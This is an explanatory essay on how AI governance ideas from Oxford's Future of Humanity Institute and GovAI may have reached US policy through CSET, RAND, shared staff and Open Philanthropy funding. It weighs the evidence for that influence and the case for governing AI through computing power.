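# How Oxford's AI governance ideas reached Washington through CSET and RAND

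## Oxford's AI governance programme, CSET and RAND

AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The field is young under that name, and a small group at the University of Oxford published a research agenda for it in 2018. Over the next six years, the US executive branch adopted several measures that resemble things the group had written about, including limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and a requirement that companies report very large training runs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington worked on the same subjects much closer to the officials who made those decisions, as did the RAND Corporation, which has advised the US military since the 1940s.

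A resemblance between two documents does not establish whether the ideas reached Washington from Oxford through CSET and RAND, or whether they changed along the way.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about the future of civilisation. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of the work that brought in funding concerned the ethics of human enhancement. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by a long-serving FHI researcher, traces the start of the institute's turn to AI to a conference in January 2011. Attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that outstrip human abilities and may escape human control.

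FHI's work on AI governance grew out of its earlier work on safety. Even if engineers learn how to build a safe system, someone still has to choose to build it that way, perhaps while a competitor is skipping the precautions. Three FHI researchers modelled that situation in 2013 and found that a winner-takes-all contest can push developers to rush. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. The program's 2018 annual report lists five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and announces a new name, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2018).

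The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become GovAI, an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's administrative home. The faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg writes as an insider and concedes that his account is biased, and the faculty might well explain these events differently.

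"The Oxford programme" is shorthand for the group at FHI and later GovAI, not for the university as a whole. The group had left the university about a year before the US government placed its first sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022.

### Two texts of 2018

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out the programme's research agenda. It defines the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. Dafoe says in the preface that it is intended for people who give priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

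The agenda describes four routes to catastrophe. Lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian state very hard to dislodge. AI could give a great power an incentive to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until humans can no longer manage it. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, which could lead to extinction. Even if the world avoids all three, people could lose much of what they value through competition, as each actor keeps giving up a little more of what it wants in order to keep pace.

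Racing makes several of these worse. A company or country that expects a large reward for arriving first has reason to spend less on caution, and Dafoe suspected that great caution before deployment might be close to necessary and sufficient for safety. On his scale, the problem is "easy" if preventing catastrophe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of building the system, of medium difficulty at 10 to 100 per cent, and hard or nearly impossible above that. A steep trade-off between safety and performance would call for more extreme solutions from governments. On this account, the people to restrain are whoever leads the field, including American laboratories.

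Dafoe's remedies are mostly international. The agenda describes four kinds of institution, each stronger than the one before:

- an agency that sets common safety standards;
- an agency that also verifies compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- an agency with enough power of its own to enforce cooperation;
- an authority that itself controls the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

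Dafoe was not especially hopeful about agreement. Cooperation is easier when compliance is simple to define and check, and when a party that gets cheated loses little, but AI looked poor on those counts. Still, the parties might come to see how much they stood to lose, and China and the West then had a relatively cooperative relationship by the standards of past arms races.

The agenda also contains material for a quite different policy. Dafoe asks what legal tools a state could use to close off AI research or "assets (like compute)", and how likely governments are to "securitize" AI research, meaning to treat it as a matter of national security. Dafoe also reasons that if a race is likely, and if close races are the most dangerous, then the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. The argument is conditional, but a Pentagon official could read it as a case for staying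 ahead. Because the agenda consists largely of open questions, almost any later policy will answer one of them, which makes the agenda hard to use as evidence of influence.

Six months earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had examined a different danger, people and organisations deliberately using AI to undermine someone else's security. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and covers technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its examples include automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each victim), swarms of thousands of tiny drones, and propaganda aimed at individuals. It leaves out a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, but calls such threats real and urgent.

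Their four recommendations are mild and include no government restrictions. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, that the field borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion.

Brundage and colleagues put their harder ideas in an appendix. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons already rely on monitoring fissile material and chemical plants, and they suggest computing hardware as an obvious candidate for similar monitoring in AI. They describe a public or semi-public database of where the world's computing resources are, which would become more valuable if governments later wanted enforceable limits on how people use the hardware. They also describe AI chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model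 off them without first deleting the original. They ask whether anyone could monitor computing resources worldwide, whether video game consoles should count, and whether a census of computing power might encourage countries to race for more of it.

In 2018, the idea that governments might monitor computing power was already linked to at least two dangers. Dafoe worried most about a contest among the most capable developers and states, while Brundage and colleagues were concerned about criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments. A later government rule might match one of these texts but not the other, so it would be easy to cite only the one that supported a preferred conclusion.

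### CSET and RAND

CSET opened in early 2019 at Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported FHI. CSET's mission was to give policymakers nonpartisan analysis of emerging technologies and their consequences for security, and it planned to focus on AI for its first two years. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he says CSET started with AI because it would have broad effects on security and because policymakers' demand for analysis had grown much faster than the supply.

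The first projects fell into three streams. Researchers would compare countries' investment, publications, data and hardware. They would study trade and workforce policy for what Matheny called "global competitions in AI", and ways to protect information from theft. They would also study how AI interacts with other strategic technologies, including how competing nations can avoid accidents and miscalculation. Matheny did not sound worried about superintelligence. He called current systems "brittle and fragile" and said that someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them.

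Dafoe's agenda is about what humanity should do, whereas Matheny asked mostly where the United States stands and what it and its allies should do. CSET may still have stood for more than American advantage. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its public case for the grant, Open Philanthropy complained that national security circles often focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to reduce accidents, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much worse. It also worried that drawing attention to AI and security might bring on regulation too early. The foundation therefore hoped that better advice would make Washington less preoccupied with winning, though this does not show that CSET's advice had that effect.

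By the time Dewey Murdick had succeeded Matheny as director, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. *Our Research*, CSET's 2026 description of its work, still lists computational power, along with talent and data, among the foundations of AI that its researchers study.

RAND is much older than CSET. The US Army Air Forces set it up in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and it became an independent non-profit two years later. During the Cold War its analysts worked on nuclear deterrence and helped to develop game theory and systems analysis as tools for military planning. It still runs research centres for the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. Much of its work answers questions from federal clients. By contrast, Murdick praised CSET's funding for leaving researchers free to choose the most important topics.

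Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. RAND researchers had already studied AI by then, and Dafoe's agenda cites a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn on AI and the risk of nuclear war. Under Matheny, RAND expanded its work on technology and security policy. Its researchers examined how to stop thieves from copying model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whether chip makers could build controls into their chips. They also tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks.

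### Offices, tools and units

Three government offices were repeatedly involved in turning researchers' AI proposals into policy. The National Security Council, which the president chairs, brings together the heads of the main foreign policy and defence departments. Its White House staff prepare decisions for the president and push the departments to agree on a common position. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates federal research policy. Neither office normally writes the detailed regulations that companies must obey.

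The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. An exporter who wants to ship a listed chip to one of them applies to BIS, which may grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. The controls apply to the seller, whom Washington can usually reach more easily than the buyer.

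*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Oxford programme, reviewed ten tools that the US government already had for shaping AI and ranked them by how likely officials were to use each one for explicit national security purposes. Export controls came third, after federal research funding and restrictions on foreign investment. The paper listed the motives for such controls as undermining a rival's ability to use AI for national security and weakening its AI and chip industries. By 2021, then, researchers in the programme could describe compute policy entirely in terms of rivalry between states, though the paper only explained what the government might do and made no recommendations.

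In the programme's 2021 review, Fischer and colleagues put the Defense Production Act further down their list. This 1950 law gives the president powers over private industry in the interest of national defence. They found it hard to imagine why and how the government would apply it to AI, beyond perhaps giving priority to chips made for its own needs. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the act to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models, so policy does not seem to have followed the review, at least on this point.

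Two units of measurement come up constantly. Compute is the computing power that people use to train or run an AI system. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its compute. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for each weight in the model and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

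6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That total differs from a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 190 years for this run. Ten thousand of them would finish in a week if they could work at full speed without a pause. Rules on which chips a company may export typically depend on speed, while rules on which training runs it must report depend on the total.

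### Comparing an early text with a government text

To tell whether a research paper and a government document contain the same idea, it helps to compare the danger each describes, the mechanism (what a government would count, inspect or withhold), whose behaviour each is meant to restrain, and the remedy, such as a register, a licence or a treaty.

An idea reached Washington intact if the danger, the mechanism and the restrained party are the same in the Oxford text and the government text. The remedy can differ somewhat, because officials usually have to make a loose suggestion exact, but a large difference is worth recording. Officials reframed an idea if they kept the mechanism but changed the danger it is meant to address or the party it restrains. An idea came from elsewhere if the government text has a better documented source outside the Oxford programme, such as an older statute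 or another institution's study.

In an invented case, Oxford researchers warn in 2019 that a spill from a very large algae tank could ruin a coastline, and they propose an international register of such tanks. In 2023 the Commerce Department starts requiring a licence to sell very large tanks to a rival country, because the rival's navy could make fuel from the algae.

| | Research paper, 2019 | Government rule, 2023 |
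|---|---|---|
| Danger | Accidental spill | Fuel for a rival's navy |
| Mechanism | Keeping track of very large tanks | Keeping track of very large tanks |
| Party restrained | All large growers, at home and abroad | Buyers in one foreign country |
| Remedy | International register | Export licence |

Officials have reframed the idea. They still treat the tanks as the thing to monitor, but for a different reason, and the burden falls on someone else. If the department had required American growers to register their tanks to prevent spills, the idea would have reached Washington largely unchanged, with a national register instead of an international one. If the 2023 rule turned out only to update a 1998 list of controlled tanks, the idea would have come from elsewhere, however closely the Oxford paper resembled it.

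The comparison cannot show whether either group read the other's work. Two groups can describe the same danger in the same words because they face the same technology, or because both borrowed from a third group. Better evidence of transmission would be a citation, a participant's testimony, or an odd detail, such as an unusual number, that two authors would be unlikely to come up with separately. A person who worked on both documents would also be better evidence, but would prove only that the ideas could have passed from one group to the other.

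The caution is especially necessary here because the early field was small and its members wrote together. Of the 26 authors of the *Malicious Use* report, seven gave FHI as an affiliation. Four were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Sandberg calls a sibling of FHI, and three were at OpenAI. Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. GovAI's annual report describes the work as "incubated and largely prepared" by GovAI and FHI, which may be a fair account of the labour but does not show who came up with each idea. *Malicious Use* notes that many disagreements remained among its co-authors, and it cites a 2017 study by Allen and Chan that covers similar ground with more attention to US national security. Sandberg also credits associates elsewhere with "the lion's share of field building" on many of FHI's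 topics.

Some of the most likely common sources are older than any of these institutions. International inspectors were accounting for fissile material decades before FHI existed, and Washington restricted exports of fast computers during the Cold War. A researcher in Oxford and an official at BIS could each have started from those precedents without knowing of the other.

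## How people and money linked Oxford to Washington

Many of the people involved knew one another. Several researchers held posts at both the Oxford programme and CSET, some at the same time, and CSET staff went on to senior jobs in the White House and the Commerce Department. Open Philanthropy funded FHI and CSET, and later RAND.

### Jason Matheny

Matheny's career spans more of these institutions than anyone else's. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he filed with the House Science Committee, lists Oxford University among his employers before IARPA. Most accounts place him at FHI, though neither this document nor CSET's biography of him names the institute. He became director of IARPA in 2015, according to RAND's profile *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'*. Dafoe did not set up the Oxford programme until 2017, so Matheny cannot have worked in it.

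Matheny already had standing in Washington on AI before CSET existed, so officials would probably have listened to him without a think tank. He co-led the national AI research plan that the White House released in 2016, and Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018.

He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, says he was deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subject at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. RAND's trustees then chose him as president from more than 200 candidates, and RAND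 still lists him in that role.

### Researchers from the Oxford programme

Helen Toner was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funded the Oxford programme. She then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a research affiliate of the programme, and joined CSET's founding team in 2019 as director of strategy. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes her as a lead co-author of the *Malicious Use* report. So at least one person who helped write an early Oxford text was working in Washington about a year after it came out. CSET now lists her as its executive director, and GovAI lists her as a board member.

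Carrick Flynn arrived at FHI with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks, Bostrom recalls in Sandberg's history of the institute. He became the programme's founding assistant director and later a research fellow at CSET, according to his CSET biography. Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* shows that he kept an Oxford affiliation while he worked at CSET. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon and came second in the Democratic primary, with about half the winner's votes.

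Remco Zwetsloot was also at CSET and the Oxford programme at the same time. According to his CSET biography, he was a research fellow at CSET and a research affiliate and doctoral scholar of the Oxford programme, and had earlier worked at OpenAI. In October 2021 he moved to CSIS, another Washington think tank (CSIS, 2021), and he later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government. At CSET he wrote mostly about immigration and the technical workforce, and in 2021 he and a colleague argued against banning Chinese science students. This work had little to do with monitoring compute or slowing a race, so an Oxford affiliation does not by itself show that someone's work at CSET spread the programme's ideas.

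Of all these moves, Lennart Heim's is the clearest case of someone taking one subject directly from the Oxford programme to an organisation that advises Washington. He led research on compute governance (the use of chips, data centres and computing power to observe or control AI development) at GovAI, the programme's successor, according to his Lawfare biography. He then joined RAND as an information scientist while remaining an adjunct fellow of GovAI. He led RAND's compute team and has since left.

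### Officials without a post in the programme

The people who went into government have rather different backgrounds. Saif Khan spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer and has two degrees in physics. me.sh's *Saif M Khan*, an unofficial profile, puts him at CSET from May 2019 to April 2022. He then took a visiting post at ARLIS while serving as a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. In August 2023 he moved to the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. The Institute for Progress, a think tank where he is now a fellow, says he was the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy.

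Ben Buchanan joined CSET's founding team as a faculty fellow and directed its work on AI and cybersecurity. He worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, first on the National Security Council staff and later as special adviser on AI, and then became a professor at Johns Hopkins University. He earned his doctorate in war studies at King's College London. The only Oxford connection in his AbeBooks biography is that Oxford University Press published his first book.

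Tarun Chhabra was a senior fellow at CSET and a fellow at the Brookings Institution before he became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security. Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra* also lists earlier posts on the council's staff and as a speechwriter at the Pentagon, which he held before CSET opened.

Jeff Alstott did not work at CSET either. He was a programme manager at IARPA, then worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny, and became founding director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy. His doctorate is from Cambridge. Neither SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025) nor the Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* lists a post at Oxford.

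| | Oxford programme | CSET | US executive branch | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | None | Founding director, 2019–2021 | IARPA director from 2015; White House, 2021–2022 | President since July 2022 |
| Toner | Research affiliate | Founding team; now executive director | None | None |
| Flynn | Founding assistant director | Research fellow | None | None |
| Zwetsloot | Research affiliate, doctoral scholar | Research fellow until 2021 | None | None |
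| Heim | Research fellow, then adjunct | None | None | Led work on compute |
| Khan | None | Research fellow, 2019–2022 | National Security Council; Commerce Department | None |
| Buchanan | None | Faculty fellow from 2019 | White House, 2021–2025 | None |
| Chhabra | None | Senior fellow | National Security Council | None |
| Alstott | None | None | IARPA; White House | Founding director of its technology and security centre |

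On this evidence, nobody in the group worked first in the Oxford programme and then in the offices that made the policy. Khan, Buchanan and Chhabra could have learned of the programme's ideas from CSET colleagues such as Toner, Flynn and Zwetsloot, or by reading the papers. Khan and Flynn were in close contact, since they wrote together about chip controls in 2020. Alstott and Matheny had other ways to encounter the same ideas, including Matheny's time at Oxford.

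### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supported the Oxford programme almost from the start. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants for Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017 and at FHI in 2018, and one for GovAI in 2020. FHI as a whole received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, according to Sandberg, although much of the second grant remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring.

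Open Philanthropy gave CSET far more, starting with a grant of $55 million over five years in January 2019. CSET announced in 2021 that the foundation had added $42 million, but Open Philanthropy lists two grants for that year, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August. These add up to $46.92 million and bring the total to $101.92 million. Press accounts usually give the total as $97 million, which is the first grant plus the $42 million CSET announced. CSET also had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $2 million in November 2019 for the cybersecurity programme that Buchanan directed.

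One of CSET's stated goals from the beginning was to prepare its staff and students for important roles in the policy community. By 2021 it was citing former staff who had moved to the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress as a sign of success. CSET and its funder had planned for people to move from CSET into government, and had said so publicly.

In 2019 the foundation also warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and the foundation made the $38.92 million grant five months later. After he moved to RAND, the foundation gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at his discretion, and he used the money for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, which records the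 gift, says that the foundation had been impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. The foundation gave RAND another $10 million in May for biosecurity research and $10.5 million in October for emerging technology, bringing its 2023 total to $26 million. It gave a further $2.5 million in May 2025, after the Biden administration had ended.

The foundation wanted to influence policy, and said it funded work to make governments and companies more likely to put good governance ideas into practice. But it was unsure which ideas were good. In its account of its grantmaking, it asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. It also said it had no concrete list of intermediate goals. At least up to 2020, the foundation seems to have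 made grants more to back particular people than to promote particular policies.

### How outside employers lend staff to government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow a specialist from a university, a non-profit or another level of government. The specialist works for the agency but keeps their old job, and their old employer usually keeps paying their salary and benefits. The agency reimburses all, some or none of that cost, depending on what it agrees with the employer. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more.

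The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of Buchanan's appointment and reported on them in April 2026. Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under the 1970 act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Based on these records, taxpayers rather than CSET's donors ultimately paid for Buchanan's time in the White House, although he kept his Georgetown professorship.

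Horizon pays its fellows itself. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group, and by October 2023 more than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, at federal agencies including the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. CSET also had its own fellowship for the State Department, and CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk* describes a former CSET analyst who advised the department on Chinese technology through that program. Under both fellowships, the donor's money can reach the person doing the work more directly than it did in Buchanan's case.

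### The conflict-of-interest charges

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) contains the fullest case against these arrangements. The critics in the article made two main objections. The first came from Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They feared that Open Philanthropy's grantees would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. This objection does not depend on anyone being corrupt, because a foundation can change what Washington talks about by paying for more people to talk about one subject.

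Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Tessa Baker of CSET said the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. CSET's range of subjects partly supports her. But Venkatasubramanian also argued that Congress might legislate on AI only once. If so, emphasising some issues could crowd out others even when every researcher is free to choose what to study.

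The second objection was financial. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had handled the original CSET grant at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Raji argued that if government licensed advanced AI, only a few large companies could meet the conditions, and companies tied to the funder would be among them. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, called the suggestion of a profit motive "misguided" and said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller developers. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

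The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's friends wanted licensing on its behalf, though a company can gain from a rule it did not request.

Politico also reported that in April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million gift to RAND, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted secrecy because the document was not final. Hiday also said the foundation's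 money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. The email is evidence that a RAND researcher was pressing a particular policy on people who could write it into law, but not that they acted on it. The executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers, not licences.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a separate complaint about Horizon, saying that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where the organisation behind them has policy interests. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the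 foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The first passage seems to conflict with Zwetsloot's statement about screening, even if nobody ever applied it as a test.

In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused large AI companies of using borrowed staff to influence the Biden administration from the inside. That September he wrote to Matheny, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), asking for a full account of RAND's part in drafting the 2023 order and the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it. He objected to Open Philanthropy's gifts and to Matheny's seats on Horizon's board and on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Much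 of the letter concerns a separate accusation, that RAND's research on misinformation had helped the administration censor Americans.

The letter is weak evidence of influence. Cruz relied largely on Politico's reporting for his account of the drafting, so the letter does not independently confirm that account. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote as though Matheny were still a trustee, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had stepped down in December 2023. RAND does not appear to have published a reply to Cruz. It had addressed some of the same points in 2023, when Hiday said that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing RAND's work and described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee".

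The Washington Examiner renewed the charge against Buchanan. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Buchanan and Matheny entered the White House. Buchanan then helped design the limits on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said that throughout his career he had wanted the United States, rather than China, to lead in AI and the technology to be safe. He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the 1970 act to bring in AI experts.

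Outsiders can't easily check his reply, but the sequence of events is weak evidence against him. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first chip controls, and a company can support an existing policy without having helped make it. The Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### Contact and influence

These records show that people had contact and the opportunity to share ideas. Toner, Flynn, Buchanan and Khan worked on neighbouring subjects at the same small organisation before two of them became officials, and they very likely discussed the Oxford programme's work. But the records cannot establish that an official adopted an idea because of a former colleague or a donor. Buchanan and Chhabra specialised in security and competition between states, and might have favoured restrictions on China even if the programme had never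 existed. Zwetsloot also attributed the network's reach to government offices' lack of technical staff. Offices without such staff will borrow them from the organisations that trained them.

Ideas travelled from officials to researchers as well as from researchers to officials. When Open Philanthropy explained in 2019 why it worried about the pursuit of technological superiority, it credited *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig is now an affiliate of GovAI and a consultant to RAND. Some of what looks like Oxford's influence on Washington may therefore have started with former Washington officials.

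Open Philanthropy's favourite example shows what better evidence looks like. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations supported work on the danger of loose Soviet nuclear weapons, including a study by Ash Carter and others. Carter and his co-authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed afterwards to draft legislation with Senate aides. The senators soon introduced a bill to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. Nunn later said the study had an "astounding effect" on him. Even in this case, by Carter's own account, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme before the briefing.

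## Computing power as the point of control

Governments find it hard to control data, algorithms and trained models, because anyone who has a copy can make another. Chips are physical objects, and developers of the most capable AI systems need thousands of them. That contrast is the starting point of the argument for compute governance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the argument at greatest length. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, GovAI, Cambridge and elsewhere. They published in February 2024, after Washington had restricted chip sales to China and told developers to report their largest training runs, so their paper cannot have caused either decision. It is still the best place to see the whole argument, which depends on five claims:

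- AI systems become more capable when developers use more compute.
- Outsiders can detect compute in large quantities.
- Whoever controls the chips can deny other people the use of them.
- Regulators can count compute.
- Very few companies can make the chips.

### The five claims and the objections to them

Developers have acted as though more compute makes AI systems more capable. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies spending more on chips.

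They had a reason to expect a return. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law. With L for loss and C for compute, it was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11 per cent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what a training run would achieve before paying for it. An official could make a similar estimate about a rival that was unable to buy the chips, which is why this technical finding became an argument for policy.

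Governments, however, worry about what a model can do rather than its loss, and Sastry and colleagues concede that ability at a particular task can improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Some powerful systems also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield reply in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that compute controls suit dangers that come from a small number of very large models, and that governments should handle small specialised models in other ways. This is a large concession, since a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous.

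Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not including cooling. A Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type that OpenAI used for GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and only around 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Their owners need building permits and a grid connection.

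A determined government could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory. Even when the building is visible, satellite images do not show what its computers are doing, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Heim and colleagues offer a partial solution. Serving customers with a finished model requires constant internet traffic, while training a model usually uses data stored on site, so a data centre's operator can often tell the two apart without looking at anyone's files. This method requires the operator's cooperation, so it is much more useful at home than in a hostile country. Detection will become harder everywhere if developers learn to train large models across many scattered data centres, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge could happen.

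The case for denying access to computing power starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, which are easier to control than ideas. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because people could pass the method on. A chip working for one user cannot do another user's calculation at the same moment, and whoever possesses it can disconnect it. Most users rent their chips from cloud companies, which can refuse to serve them.

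Buchanan, who helped design the chip controls, described "the best counterargument I never heard" in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a conversation recorded in late 2025. The argument was that the US government could write such rules but not enforce them, because buyers would set up subsidiaries and BIS was "chronically underfunded". He rejected it, saying that the government should enforce the rules and could build the capacity to do so. That may be so, but actual enforcement matters more than the ability to enforce in principle.

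A second weakness is that denying someone chips does not stop them from obtaining a finished model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to intervene early, because regulators would never find every copy and a model could do serious damage even while it remained inside the company that made it. They argue that regulators would therefore have to supervise training as well as use, and that compute is the easiest part of training to supervise.

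Computing power can be measured much more accurately than the talent of a research team. In an early example, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, by two methods. The first multiplied the number of training images by the operations required per image and the number of passes through the set, which gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second assumed that the two graphics chips used for training ran at a third of their top speed for five or six days, which gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI was aiming only to be right within a factor of two or three.

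The count may still measure the wrong thing, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, and developers can improve a model cheaply after training. Sastry and colleagues agree that compute is only a rough proxy for capability and hope that direct tests will allow more precise rules. Until those tests are good enough, regulators can at least use compute to decide which developers to examine more closely.

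Computing power is easier to control because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes to print the circuits. Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of data-centre AI chips. Some steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compares this concentration with the nuclear industry, where 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive products that governments monitor.

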